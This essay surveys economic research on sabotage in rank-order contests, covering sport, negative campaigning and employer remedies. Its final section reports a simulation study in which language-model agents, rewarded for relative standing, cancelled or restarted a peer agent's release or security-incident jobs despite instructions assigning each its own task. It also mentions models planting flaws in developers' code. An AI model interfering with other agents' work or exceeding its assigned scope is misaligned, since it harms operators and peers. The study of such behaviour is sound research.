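The Spanish study guards against this problem better than the judo study because it includes a comparison competition. If referees had become stricter in general, the same teams should have received more cards in both competitions. Referees could still have changed only in the league, but they had no obvious reason to, because the reform concerned points and not fouls. In judo, the reform changed what a penalty meant, so referees had a direct reason to award penalties differently.

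A reform in American basketball avoids the difficulty in another way. In 1978, as Palacios-Huerta describes, a league added a third referee to each match. If players had behaved as before, the extra referee should have caught more fouls. But McCormick and Tollison (1984) found that the number of fouls called fell by more than 30%, so players had probably become more careful. Judo's penalty counts are harder to interpret, because more lenient penalties could make fighters offend more and referees penalize more readily, and both would raise the count. Even the basketball result doesn't prove that the earlier fouls were sabotage, since players can also avoid accidental fouls by taking more care.

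Even a deliberate offence may not be sabotage. A fighter can receive a shido for bending back an opponent's finger, which is clearly sabotage, but also for stepping outside the contest area or failing to attack. A fighter who is too tired or frightened to attack isn't necessarily hindering anyone. Weaker fighters may have received more shidos partly because strong opponents left them unable to do anything else. Counting each kind of offence separately would show how much of the increase in 2009 came from acts that directly obstructed the opponent.

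Legal defending also lowers an opponent's chances of scoring, but it is part of the performance in football. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's evidence on fouls is therefore more relevant to sabotage than their evidence on line-ups, though both help explain why a bigger reward for winning did not produce more goals.

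## Negative campaigning in elections

An election for a single office is a rank-order tournament because only the top candidate wins. A candidate can win by raising his own support or by lowering an opponent's, and Chowdhury and Gürtler count the second as sabotage. Unlike fouls in sport, most attacks on political opponents are legal. One of Chowdhury and Gürtler's examples is a Conservative Party advertisement from the 1997 British election that gave the Labour leader, Tony Blair, demonic eyes. Blair won by a landslide. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, calculate that John Kerry and George W. Bush spent $522 million in the 2004 US presidential campaign, about 70% of it on negative advertising.

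### Who attacks whom

*Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) divides the voters in a two-candidate race into each candidate's supporters and the undecided. Positive campaigning wins over undecided voters, with diminishing returns. Negative campaigning makes some of the opponent's supporters undecided, but it also puts off some of the attacker's own. Each candidate splits his resources between the two to maximize his lead in votes. In equilibrium, the front-runner attacks less and promotes himself more than his opponent does.

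Suppose the front-runner in a race has 45% of voters, the challenger has 35% and the rest are undecided. An attack makes 10% of the opponent's supporters and 4% of the attacker's own supporters undecided, and undecided voters eventually split evenly. If the challenger attacks, the front-runner loses 4.5 percentage points and the challenger loses 1.4, so the gap narrows by 3.1. If the front-runner attacks, the gap widens by only 1.7, because fewer voters support the opponent and more support the attacker.

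The result depends on attacks doing more damage to a candidate with more supporters. In the basic two-player tournament, a unit of sabotage does the same damage to anyone, and the favourite and the underdog sabotage each other equally. Evidence from real campaigns fits Skaperdas and Grofman's version better. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari's *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* cites research suggesting that candidates are more likely to attack when they trail in the polls, have less money than their rivals or face an incumbent. But trailing candidates may also attack because they have less to lose.

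Skaperdas and Grofman's results for three candidates apply to plurality elections, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. No candidate attacks the weaker of his two opponents, so the front-runner may attack only the runner-up, the other two may attack only the front-runner, and nobody attacks the candidate in last place. If that candidate is so far behind that he can only be a spoiler, he attacks no one.

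This is a more extreme version of Münster's prediction that contestants mainly sabotage the strongest rival. Testing it requires knowing whom each advertisement attacks, but the large American data set that Gandhi and colleagues used does not record this.

### Personal qualities and policy

In *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning*, Harrington and Hess (1996) model an election in which voters disagree about policy but all value the same personal qualities, such as competence. A candidate can use positive campaigning to make his own policies look more moderate, or negative campaigning to make his opponent's look more extreme. Harrington and Hess predict that the candidate with less attractive personal qualities runs the more negative campaign.

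*Negative Campaigning in a Probabilistic Voting Model* (Brueckner and Lee 2013) predicts that the more centrist candidate attacks more. It points out that the two candidates in the model discussed above appeal equally to the voter who decides the election. The one with less personal appeal must therefore be closer to that voter on policy, which makes the two models' predictions similar.

To see why, suppose that voters' views are spread evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and voters place one candidate at 0.4 and the other at 0.8. If the first candidate makes himself look slightly more right-wing, he pleases the 60% of voters to his right and displeases the 40% to his left, for a net gain proportional to 0.2. If he makes his opponent look slightly more right-wing, she displeases the 80% to her left and pleases the 20% to her right, so his gain is proportional to 0.6. He therefore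 gains three times as much from an attack as from self-promotion, if both shift perceptions equally. His opponent gains three times as much from self-promotion as from an attack.

Neither model covers attacks on an opponent's character, but Brueckner and Lee describe an extension by Chakrabarti (2007) that does. In that extension, each candidate attacks where he already has the advantage. The candidate with better personal qualities attacks the other's character, while the more centrist candidate attacks the other's policies.

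These models are hard to test because researchers would need to measure how voters see each candidate before the campaign changes their minds. Brueckner and Lee note that no existing empirical findings bear directly on whether centrists attack more.

### Attack advertisements in small and large fields

Dilution is easier to test, because the number of candidates is easy to observe. Since bystanders share the benefit of an attack, attacks should be rarer in larger fields. General elections in the United States are nearly always between two candidates, so Gandhi and colleagues studied primaries, in which a party's voters choose its nominee and the number of candidates varies. They matched the results of 343 primaries for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives in 2002, 2004 and 2008 with records of candidates' television advertisements. They counted candidates who won at least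 10% of the vote as viable.

| Share of advertisements that | Two viable candidates | More than two |
|---|---|---|
| Contained any attack | 41.0% | 17.6% |
| Spent at least half their time attacking | 26.4% | 12.1% |
| Did nothing but attack | 17.4% | 7.9% |

They found that an advertisement was 25 percentage points more likely to contain an attack in a two-candidate race, after adjusting for factors including the office, the party, the time left before the election and whether an incumbent was running. The gap appeared in every election year they examined, including 2000, and ranged from 17 to 29 points.

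Counting only candidates who received at least 10% of the final vote can mislead, because a successful attack could push a third candidate below that cutoff and make the race look like a two-way contest. But Gandhi and colleagues also counted everyone on the ballot, which attacks during the campaign cannot change, and the gap was still about 20 points.

Attacks were 23 points less common in races with three viable candidates than in races with two, and the gap was the same for races with four or more. Dilution implies a further, smaller decline with a fourth candidate, but only about a tenth of the races had four or more viable candidates, so the data may not be precise enough to show it.

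Closeness could also explain part of the pattern if close races attract fewer candidates and more attacks. When Gandhi and colleagues compared races with similar winning margins, the gap in attacks between races with fewer and more candidates shrank to about 10 points. The gap was 28 points in races decided by 5 points or less and 16 points in the others. This fits their explanation that attacking one rival can help a third candidate, which is riskier when that candidate might win.

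Another possibility is that candidates in a large field hold back to avoid making enemies throughout their party. If that restraint ends once someone attacks, the difference should then disappear. In two-candidate races, the opponent answered the first attack with another 51% of the time. In three-candidate races, at least one of the other two candidates did so only 21% of the time. This is good evidence against restraint that ends with the first attack, but party pressure could continue to restrain candidates after one of them ignores it.

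The study remains the best field evidence for dilution. It also suits the theory unusually well because candidates nearly always attack one rival at a time. Dilution would not discourage attacks on the whole field, but Gandhi and colleagues found none when they spot-checked the advertisements.

Countries with many parties seem to have less negative campaigns. Ridout and Walter (2013), cited by Gandhi and colleagues, found that campaigns in New Zealand became more positive after the country adopted a more proportional voting system in 1996 and gained more parties. One country's reform is weak evidence by itself, since much else about campaigning may have changed at the same time. *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, which uses advertisements from Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, suggests that the effect of competition on campaign strategy also depends on the electoral system.

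### The third candidate's gain

Galasso and colleagues tested directly whether a third candidate benefits when one rival attacks another. They ran a field experiment during the 2015 mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. Armando Lamberti, a challenger to the incumbent, let them randomize his door-to-door campaign. In 18 of the town's 55 precincts, volunteers promoted his ideas in person and in leaflets. In another 18, they criticized the incumbent's record on taxes, waste and debt. They did not canvass the remaining 19.

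The other main challenger's vote share was 3.7 percentage points higher in precincts where Lamberti's volunteers attacked the incumbent than in those where they campaigned positively. This estimate is rough because it compares only 36 precincts, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 7 points. The incumbent lost 0.4 points and Lamberti lost 0.8, but neither loss is distinguishable from zero. Together, these losses account for only a third of the other challenger's gain. The rest would have to come from minor candidates, who together won about 30% of the vote, or from chance.

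Even if the gain is real, voters whom Lamberti turned against the incumbent may have chosen the other challenger because Lamberti, who finished a distant third, was less likely to win. To rule this out, Galasso and colleagues asked 2,971 Italians to vote in an imaginary town where all the candidates had similar backgrounds and equal chances. Actors played the candidates in short videos. Depending on the version, one challenger presented his plans, criticized the incumbent calmly, or made the same criticisms while shouting and pounding the table. The table below shows each candidate's percentage of the vote.

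| | Positive message | Calm attack | Aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two candidates** | | | |
| Attacker | 54.0 | 46.0 | 32.5 |
| Target | 46.0 | 54.0 | 67.5 |
| **Three candidates** | | | |
| Attacker | 29.4 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Target | 34.7 | 30.0 | 30.7 |
| Third candidate | 35.9 | 53.0 | 54.4 |

The third candidate gained 17 points from a calm attack, about 12 from the attacker and 5 from the target, though the target's loss could be due to chance. The gain came mainly because voters turned against the attacker, whom they saw as less cooperative, more extreme and less likely to make a good mayor. In Konrad's argument, by contrast, bystanders benefit because the attack weakens the target.

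This backlash also hurt the attacker when he had only one opponent. A candidate facing these voters should never attack, however many rivals he has, so the experiment can't explain why two-candidate campaigns are so negative. It probably exaggerates the backlash, because the participants had no party loyalties and no earlier opinion of the incumbent. The challenger also attacked instead of presenting his plans, and some participants may have rated him lower for that omission. Real candidates face the same trade-off whenever they spend money on an attack.

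### Effects on votes and turnout

Research on real campaigns finds little evidence that attacks win votes. According to Galasso and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) found that negative campaigns may be more memorable but are not an effective way to win votes and don't seem to reduce turnout. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* reports that later studies have generally confirmed the finding about votes. When attacks make the target less popular, they tend to hurt the attacker's popularity even more. Yet 69% of the $2.1 billion spent on advertising in the 2022 US midterm elections paid for attacks.

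A candidate who divides a budget sensibly will shift money between positive and negative messages until an extra dollar wins as many votes on either. In a field experiment by Arceneaux and Nickerson (2010), visits from volunteers influenced voters, but it made little difference whether the message was positive or negative. That is roughly what one would expect from well-run campaigns. This budgeting argument doesn't explain why candidates would make attacks that leave them worse off.

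Galasso and colleagues report that attacks by outside groups produce less backlash than attacks by candidates, so candidates can avoid some of the backlash by letting these groups attack for them. Candidates have done this more since 2010, when the US Supreme Court removed restrictions on campaign advertising by outside groups. After the Democratic convention in 2016, for example, 14 of the 15 advertisements from one group supporting Hillary Clinton attacked Donald Trump. Leaving attacks to outside groups also weakens a 2002 law that was meant to discourage attacks by requiring candidates to state in their advertisements that they approve the message.

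Attacks could raise or lower turnout. Suppose someone votes only if she rates one candidate at least 2 points above the other, and currently rates them 6 and 5. She will vote if an attack lowers the second candidate's rating to 3, but will still stay home if it lowers the first candidate's to 5. In *Contest with attack and defense*, Soubeyran (2009) uses a formal model to examine the direction of the effect on turnout.

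The evidence is divided too. In an experiment by Ansolabehere and colleagues (1994), watching negative advertisements lowered average voting intentions by 5%, but Freedman and Goldstein (1999) found that exposure to negative advertising mobilized voters. Intentions stated just after an advertisement may not last until election day, and in studies of real campaigns, the excitement of a close race can be mistaken for an effect of the attacks. Some research suggests that the attacks that keep people at home are those that are abusive or come late in the campaign.

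The Italian field experiment avoids both weaknesses because it randomized the message and measured actual turnout. After adjusting for the previous election, Galasso and colleagues found that turnout was 0.1 percentage points lower with the negative message, and a fall of more than about 2 points is unlikely. But the negative leaflets were mild. In a later survey, only 35% of voters who had received the negative message considered Lamberti's campaign negative, compared with 23% of those who had received the positive one.

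As in a tournament, the candidates' chances of winning an election add up to one, but the number of votes cast is not fixed. The attacker's margin improves by one vote if a supporter of the target stays at home and by two if the supporter switches sides. A candidate can therefore win by lowering turnout, which harms voters, who are not contestants.

### When an attack is a service

A true attack can help voters choose, because candidates rarely advertise their own failings and their opponents have the best reason to look for them. Li and Li (2013) note that earlier research focused on whether negative campaigns alienate voters, while more recent work suggests they provide valuable information.

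Brueckner and Lee describe a model by Polborn and Yi (2006) in which voters can learn unfavourable facts about a candidate only from the opponent. A candidate campaigns positively if he has something good to reveal about himself or if his opponent has no serious weaknesses. Voters therefore also learn something about the attacker from an attack, since he might have talked about his own merits if he had more of them. They could think less of him for this reason even if they had no objection to attacks, so a backlash alone does not show that they consider an attack unfair.

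Ordinary sabotage tends to make it harder for the ablest contestants to win, but true attacks could make it easier. A true attack requires a real fault, so it does more damage to a candidate who has more to hide. This advantage depends on whether voters can recognize false attacks, because a lie they believe helps the attacker as much as the truth.

Even a true attack can mislead voters if it makes a minor fault seem important. Voters may also hear more about the front-runner's faults because he is the better target. In Skaperdas and Grofman's model of a three-candidate race, nobody has a reason to expose the candidate in last place. If he later became a serious contender, voters would know less about his faults than about the other candidates'.

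## Designing a contest against sabotage

An election for one office has one prize, and nobody can offer the runner-up half of it. An employer who ranks workers has more freedom, because he chooses the prizes, the contestants and the judges. A self-interested contestant sabotages a rival up to the point where

gain in win chance × prize spread = marginal cost of sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler use this condition to sort most remedies into those that reduce the benefit of sabotage and those that raise its cost. Nearly all of these remedies also weaken the incentive to work or give up an advantage of ranking, so a remedy is worth using only if it costs the employer less than the sabotage does.

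### How far to compress pay

The most direct remedy is to reduce the prize spread. The calculation below uses the two-player example, rather than Lazear's own model, to illustrate his result that some compression is efficient.

Suppose that a unit of output is worth V to the employer, μ units of effort cost a worker μ²/2, and s units of sabotage cost him k × s²/2. Write x for the prize spread times g(0), which is what a worker gains by moving one unit ahead. He adds effort and sabotage until the last unit of each costs x, so

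μ = x and s = x/k

Each worker loses x/k units of output to the other's sabotage. The net gain from his work is therefore

V(x − x/k) − x²/2 − x²/(2k)

Raising x slightly adds output worth V(1 − 1/k) and costs of x(1 + 1/k). The net gain is largest where these are equal:

x = V × (k − 1)/(k + 1)

If V is 1 and k is 4, the best x is 0.6. With a g(0) of 0.1, that requires a prize spread of 6, compared with 10 if sabotage were impossible. Narrowing the spread from 10 to 6 reduces output per worker from 0.75 to 0.45, but it also reduces the cost of effort and sabotage from 0.625 to 0.225, so the net gain rises from 0.125 to 0.225. The employer shares in this increase because workers who bear lower costs will accept lower average pay, though he would miss it if he looked only at output.

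| Cost of sabotage relative to effort (k) | Best spread | Net gain at best spread | Net gain at a spread of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Sabotage impossible | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When k is 1 or less, a prize produces at least as much damage as work, and no tournament is worth holding. When k is 4, compression recovers only about a quarter of the loss from sabotage. Doubling the cost of sabotage would then add slightly more than compression did, so an employer has reason to also look for other remedies.

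Lazear's result applies among people who compete with each other. A firm that fears sabotage among its salesmen has no reason to narrow the pay gap between salesmen and accountants. Lazear acknowledges that better workers may resent compressed pay.

The laboratory experiments support narrowing the gap between prizes, although sabotage responded less to the gap than the model predicted and persisted even when pay was equal. Dugar and Kamei conclude from their work with vegetable packers that a narrower gap may be better where firms rely on peer evaluation or cannot easily monitor sabotage, while a wide gap can work where outsiders assess performance reliably.

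### Paying for results without a ranking

Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Drago and Turnbull (1991) recommend motivating people without a tournament if sabotage is a serious threat. One possibility is to base everyone's pay on the team's joint success, so that no member should want to hold another back.

Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, show that this fails if the employer decides how to divide the reward after the workers have had a chance to help or hinder each other. In their model, two workers contribute to a project and earn something only if it succeeds. Before they start, each can make the other's work easier or harder without any effort. If one worker makes his colleague's work harder, the employer can get progress more cheaply from him than from the colleague, so it offers him a larger reward to work more. Each worker therefore hinders the other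 as much as he can. A scientist in a drug company might withhold findings from a colleague for this reason, even though he wants the drug to succeed.

The employer can prevent sabotage by promising to pay both workers the same amount, without saying how much. Hindering a colleague then only makes success less likely, so both workers help each other as much as they can. In one of the paper's examples, the promise raises the employer's expected profit by about 4% when sabotage can raise a worker's costs by an eighth, and by about 26% when it can double them. Laws that require equal pay for comparable work make the promise more credible.

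Equal pay may leave the abler worker worse off. In another example, the employer would pay the abler worker 0.525 and the other 0.475 if the project succeeded, but pays each 0.5 if it has promised equal pay. The employer's profit rises slightly under the promise, while the abler worker's expected gain falls from 0.348 to 0.334, even though he now gets help. He might leave if he had a good offer elsewhere.

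The promise of equal pay is also unnecessary when each worker's contribution makes the other's much more effective. Hindering a colleague then makes one's own work less useful, so the workers help each other anyway, and equal pay only stops the employer from rewarding the more productive one. Bose and colleagues assume that sabotage takes no effort. They suggest that if it took some, a small difference in pay might be better than none, which would be close to Lazear's advice.

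*Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (Dutcher, 2024) cites indirect evidence from a garment factory studied by Hamilton and colleagues (2003), where able workers were willing to help less able ones after the firm switched from individual to team pay. But the French students sabotaged each other even though they all earned the same fixed wage, so equal pay may not be enough to prevent sabotage if people can see who is ahead.

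An absolute standard removes the financial motive more completely, because damaging a colleague does nothing for a worker's chances of earning the bonus. Its cost to the employer depends on how much luck the workers share. Suppose luck is normally distributed and the common shock has four times the variance of each worker's private luck. The common shock cancels when two workers are compared, so the difference in their outputs has twice the variance of one worker's private luck, while a single worker's output has five times that variance. If the standard equals the output the employer expects, the bonus has to be about 1.6 times the prize spread to produce the same effort. Risk-averse workers would also want higher average pay to accept the extra risk. If the workers share no luck, the bonus can be about 30% smaller than the prize spread, and the employer gives up nothing by dropping the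 comparison.

An absolute standard also requires someone to measure output, and workers have to trust the result. Ishida points out that a tournament lets the employer fix the total prize money in advance, which matters when nobody outside the firm can verify performance. Because the employer must pay the prize to someone, it can't save money by claiming that nobody did well, as it could if it had promised a bonus for good work.

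### Rivals who are out of reach

A firm with one vacancy can't promise the job to everyone who reaches a standard, but it can consider outside candidates, whom its workers are unable to harm. *External Recruitment as an Incentive Device* (Chen, 2005) shows that this lowers the return to sabotage relative to the return to work, because better work helps an insider against every candidate, while sabotage helps him only against his colleagues.

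Suppose two equally strong insiders compete and luck takes the logit form. Each raises his chance of winning at a rate of 0.25 per unit of effort or sabotage. If an equally strong outsider applies, the rate falls to 0.22 for effort and 0.11 for sabotage. Raising the prize by an eighth restores the incentive to work, but sabotage is still worth only half as much as it was without the outsider. A third insider would reduce the gain from harming any one rival equally, but he could also sabotage others and be sabotaged himself.

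Chan (1996), in *External Recruitment versus Internal Promotion*, is more concerned that outside candidates reduce insiders' chances of promotion and therefore their incentive to work. A larger prize can make up for this only to a limited extent, partly because it may encourage office politics. The firm can instead give insiders a head start. If this lowers the outsider's chance of winning to 20%, the return to effort rises to 0.24, but the return to sabotage also rises, to 0.16, so the firm loses part of the protection against sabotage that the outsider provided.

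Recruiting outsiders may also make it safer to let workers agree not to sabotage each other. Chen finds that this can prevent collusion, presumably because an outsider is not part of the agreement and would get the job if the insiders idled.

Lazear suggested keeping rivals apart. A salesman in Leeds would find it hard to tamper with the files of a salesman in Bristol. In the earlier example, separation that doubled the cost of sabotage would raise the net gain from 0.225 to 0.34 and let the employer widen the spread from 6 to 7.8. But separation also makes it harder for workers to help each other. Separated workers share less luck, so comparing them is less useful. Separation therefore suits people who work independently but face the same market. Chowdhury and Gürtler report Lazear's proposal without any evidence of how well it works.

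### Detection, penalties and revenge

In the example, stopping sabotage takes an expected penalty of 1 per unit of damage at a prize spread of 10, but only 0.6 at a spread of 6. Combining a penalty with a smaller spread can therefore stop sabotage when neither would alone. With a spread of 6 and an expected penalty of 0.6, nobody sabotages, and the net gain per worker is 0.42 before the cost of detection, compared with 0.5 if sabotage were impossible.

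People seem to respond to penalties, as judo fighters did when their first offence was no longer penalised. In an office, however, the employer has to notice sabotage before punishing it. If a firm punishes only the sabotage it can prove, workers may also switch to kinds it can't prove, such as giving a rival a harsh rating.

In many contests, the most an organizer can do to a saboteur is take away his prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe Curry and Mongrain's (2009) model of cheating, which they consider similar enough to apply to sabotage. In the model, an organizer deters offenders more by giving forfeited prizes to other contestants than by keeping them.

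Suppose two evenly matched workers compete for a prize spread of 10, and one of them thinks the employer has a 20% chance of catching and disqualifying the other. If the employer keeps forfeited prizes, this worker has a 50% chance of winning. If the employer gives them to the runner-up, he has a 60% chance, because he may collect the prize even after losing. Disqualification would therefore cost him 6 on average instead of 5. Being ahead also becomes a fifth less valuable, since he gets the prize anyway if the employer disqualifies his rival. He then has less reason to sabotage, but also less reason to work. A runner-up who would inherit the prize also has a reason to accuse the winner falsely.

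An employer could leave some of the punishment to the victims, since fear of revenge seems to have deterred sabotage in laboratory experiments. This works only if victims can identify the saboteur and will meet him again. But Chowdhury and Gürtler report an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) suggesting that if people can retaliate against retaliation, the harm may escalate until everyone gets the worst possible outcome. Naming saboteurs is therefore safer if the employer punishes them himself.

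Contestants may also take revenge on the organizer by destroying output he would have received. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's 2005 experiment, participants sabotaged each other more often when the employer had chosen low prizes than when the experimenters had imposed them. Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that organizers should be generous, but that advice looks doubtful because higher total pay did not reduce sabotage in Harbring and Irlenbusch's later experiment. Organizers may reduce sabotage more by avoiding decisions that look mean than by paying extra.

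The organizer could also try to admit only people who would feel bad about sabotaging a colleague. Such people are hard to identify, and those who wouldn't feel bad have no reason to stay away. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that employers could get some help from assessment centres, where they observe applicants doing exercises, but expect these to be far from perfect.

### Judges and information

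An employer can prevent rivals from filing false reports on each other by having someone else judge their work. Steeper prizes improved the vegetable packers' work much more when an outside expert judged it than when their rivals did. An independent judge may therefore allow an employer to keep a prize spread that he would otherwise have to reduce.

The employer has to pay an outside judge, who may know less about the work than the contestants do. That lack of knowledge hardly matters in packing tomatoes, but it might in research. One compromise is to have the work judged by colleagues who are not competing for the same prize. Contestants may also waste effort trying to flatter or bribe a single judge. Even a fair judge can't protect a contestant whose files a rival has deleted, because the judge will correctly report that the work is missing.

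In a contest with several rounds, the employer can hide the interim standings so that saboteurs don't know whom to target. Chowdhury and Gürtler think that restricting information may be the most important policy. In the experiment that tested it, hiding the standings increased effort in the early rounds. But the winners of earlier contests are usually public knowledge, so people can guess who is likely to lead the next one. Bringing in new contestants of unknown ability from time to time makes the leader harder to guess.

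Concealment is least useful among close colleagues. Münster assumes that contestants know each other's abilities well and that their superiors know much less, which describes many offices fairly well. Hiding scores there would deprive superiors of information that potential saboteurs already have. Ishida's fast track and late selection suit this situation better because they do not depend on hiding workers' output from each other. Hiding a ranking also removes its motivating effect, which was considerable among the French students.

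The employer may also be able to change when sabotage is possible. In Kräkel's model, contestants see whether they have been helped or harmed before they start work. Harming a stronger opponent would make the contest closer and force both to work harder. A contestant may therefore prefer to help the opponent, which leaves the employer with less sabotage but also less effort.

### Prizes that protect the strongest

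The remedies described so far reduce sabotage. An employer who mainly wants to identify the best people could instead try to direct sabotage away from them, for example by letting everyone except the last-placed contestant win, as in the model by Yumoto (2003).

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara finish last with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Very bad luck is more common than very good luck, so the distribution of luck is the mirror image of the one in the winner-take-all example. The table shows how much one unit of each activity lowers a contestant's chance of finishing last.

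| | Harming Anna | Harming Ben | Harming Clara | Own effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (0.2) | – | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Ben (0.3) | 0.06 | – | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Clara (0.5) | 0.10 | 0.15 | – | 0.25 |

Everyone now gains least from harming Anna. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that able people are therefore willing to enter such contests. In a contest with several rounds, able contestants also have a reason to work hard early, because falling behind attracts sabotage. The drawback is that Anna, who is fairly safe, has the least reason to work, while Clara has the most reason to work but also gains the most from sabotage.

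Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, analyse contests with three contestants and three different prizes. Harming the stronger rival usually does more to raise a contestant's chance of finishing first, while harming the weaker one does more to keep him out of last place. His choice of target therefore depends on the gap between the first and second prizes and the gap between the second and third. In the simplest case, where luck is equally likely to take any value within a wide range, the stronger rival is the better target if the first gap is larger, as with prizes of 10, 2 and 0, and the weaker rival is better if the second gap is larger, as with prizes of 10, 8 and 0.

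Huang and colleagues find an equilibrium in which nobody sabotages the most able of three contestants, given suitable prizes and sufficiently high costs of effort and sabotage. The two more able contestants sabotage the least able one, who sabotages the one in the middle. The most able contestant also works hardest, so the employer learns more about ability from the result than from that of a winner-take-all contest in which sabotage has made the contestants' chances of winning more equal.

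Whether such prizes reduce effort depends on how luck is distributed. Drugov and Ryvkin show that a single top prize produces the most total effort when extreme luck is rare. Rewarding everyone but the last is best under some distributions in which extreme luck is common, such as power laws. These distributions have a decreasing failure rate, which means that the more good luck someone has already had, the less likely it is to stop there. Huang and colleagues, however, assume an increasing failure rate when they show that equal first and second prizes turn sabotage toward the weak. Their proof that this prize structure protects the strong therefore doesn't cover the conditions under which it is best for effort. With normally distributed luck, an employer who adopted it would probably give up some effort in return for better selection.

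These results are theoretical, and real contestants may not redirect their sabotage as predicted. The French students mainly harmed whoever was directly above them, who is not always the weakest rival. A firm with one vacancy also cannot promote two people. It could pay the runner-up a bonus, but the promotion may be worth so much that the gap between first and second place remains the larger one.

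The table below summarizes when each remedy is likely to help and when it may do more harm than good. An employer can combine several remedies, such as a moderate prize spread and an independent judge.

| Remedy | Works best when | Backfires when |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller prize spread | Sabotage is cheap and hard to detect | Sabotage is already difficult, so the main effect is less work |
| Equal pay for team success | Members can easily help or hinder each other and have similar abilities | The ablest member leaves, or members would have helped each other anyway |
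| Absolute standard | Output is easy to measure and workers share little luck | Shared luck is large, or workers don't trust the employer's measurements |
| Outside candidates | Outsiders are serious contenders whom insiders cannot harm | Insiders lose hope of promotion and stop trying |
| Separating rivals | People work independently but face the same market | The job depends on cooperation |
| Detection and penalties | Sabotage leaves evidence | Saboteurs switch to harm that nobody can prove |
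| Passing on forfeited prizes | Investigators are reliable | Runners-up make false accusations |
| Retaliation by victims | Victims can identify the culprit and will meet him again | Each act of revenge provokes another |
| Hidden interim standings | Contestants don't know each other's abilities | Colleagues can see who is ahead, or need feedback to improve |
| Independent judges | Sabotage consists of false or harsh reports | The judge doesn't understand the work or is open to flattery and bribes |
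| Several winners, or a penalty only for last place | Selecting able people matters more than total effort | The ablest relax, or the firm needs the people who become targets |

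## AI agents rewarded for beating other agents

Companies increasingly run several AI agents on the same computer systems. An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or cancelling a job, and receives the results. Whoever runs the agents might score them against each other for the same reasons that employers rank workers. Agents that share files and machines also have many ways to spoil each other's work.

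An agent that pursues a relative reward should be expected to harm a rival under the same conditions as a self-interested worker. Software meets some of these conditions more easily, because a harmful command takes no more effort than a useful one. An agent also has no job or reputation to lose, so it faces no penalty unless its operator builds one in. Without one, the only remaining restraint is any reluctance to do harm that the model acquired in training. The prediction also assumes that the agent acts on the reward, which it may not do if the reward is only a sentence in its instructions.

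Writing on AI safety often uses "sabotage" to mean a model undermining its own developers or users, for instance by hiding a flaw in code they asked it to write. This is closer to the old labour-relations sense, in which the victim was the employer, and unlike sabotage in a tournament, it requires no rival or ranking. Evidence about one kind of sabotage is of little use in predicting the other, because a model that would never plant a flaw in its developer's code might still cancel a rival agent's job if it thought the developer wanted it to win.

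### Two agents with separate tasks

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests the theory most directly, using a simulation. Two copies of the same model each had to get a software release through a series of automated jobs by the twelfth round, using a shared pool of machines. Written instructions assigned each agent its own release, but the system let either agent cancel or restart the other's jobs, which could reduce the other's score from 100 to 0. An agent that played perfectly could finish by round 10 without touching the other's work.

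The reward was

Rᵢ = (1 − λ)Sᵢ + λ(50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2)

where Sᵢ is the agent's own score, Sⱼ is its peer's, and λ says how much relative standing counts. This is the linear pay formula in another form. Taking a point from the peer is worth λ/(2 − λ) times as much as earning one. If λ is 1, the two are worth the same, and ruining a peer's finished release earns 50 points. If λ is 0, it earns nothing.

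Kanchi varied whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the agent's list of possible actions included the harmful one, and whether the instructions stated what that action would achieve. Agents always had the tools to interfere, even when the harmful action was not listed. Three models each played 52 episodes under each of the eight combinations. The table shows the number of episodes in which an agent interfered with its peer's release.

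| Reward | Harmful action | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Kanchi understates the role of the incentive by calling the way the action is presented decisive instead. When the instructions listed the action and stated its payoff, switching from an independent to a competitive reward raised the total from 9 to 118 of 156 episodes. Without a stated payoff, the competitive reward had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5.

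The agents could already do harm before the action was listed. Listing it may have drawn their attention to an option they would otherwise have overlooked, but it can also look like a suggestion. The same doubt applies to laboratory participants who see a sabotage option on the screen. GLM-5 also returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the conditions without the listing, so some of its zeros are missing answers.

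The nine cases under an independent reward need another explanation, because that reward gave agents nothing for harming a peer. The agents may have done it to free some of the shared machines, or they may have treated the listed action as advice.

Under the competitive reward, the models' written reasoning referred to the formula or relative standing in 341 of 383 harmful acts, and often included the calculation. This is some evidence that the models were responding to the reward, though written reasoning does not always reliably show why a model acted.

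The agent that started behind didn't finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes analysed. Since linear rewards give an agent a reason to damage its rival even when it can't win, the losing agents may have interfered because they had no other way to improve their scores. A second simulation partly addresses this possibility by giving two agents enough time to each resolve a security incident before a deadline. Sonnet 4.5 still interfered with its peer's incident in 27 of 40 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. The peer missed its deadline in 15 of Sonnet's episodes and 14 of DeepSeek's.

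In an earlier version of the security simulation, with only ten episodes per condition, interference again became more common when the instructions listed the action and described its effect. GLM-5 interfered once when the action wasn't listed, although Kanchi writes that no model did. GPT-6 Astra never interfered, but it returned no text in most of its calls, so this isn't evidence of restraint.

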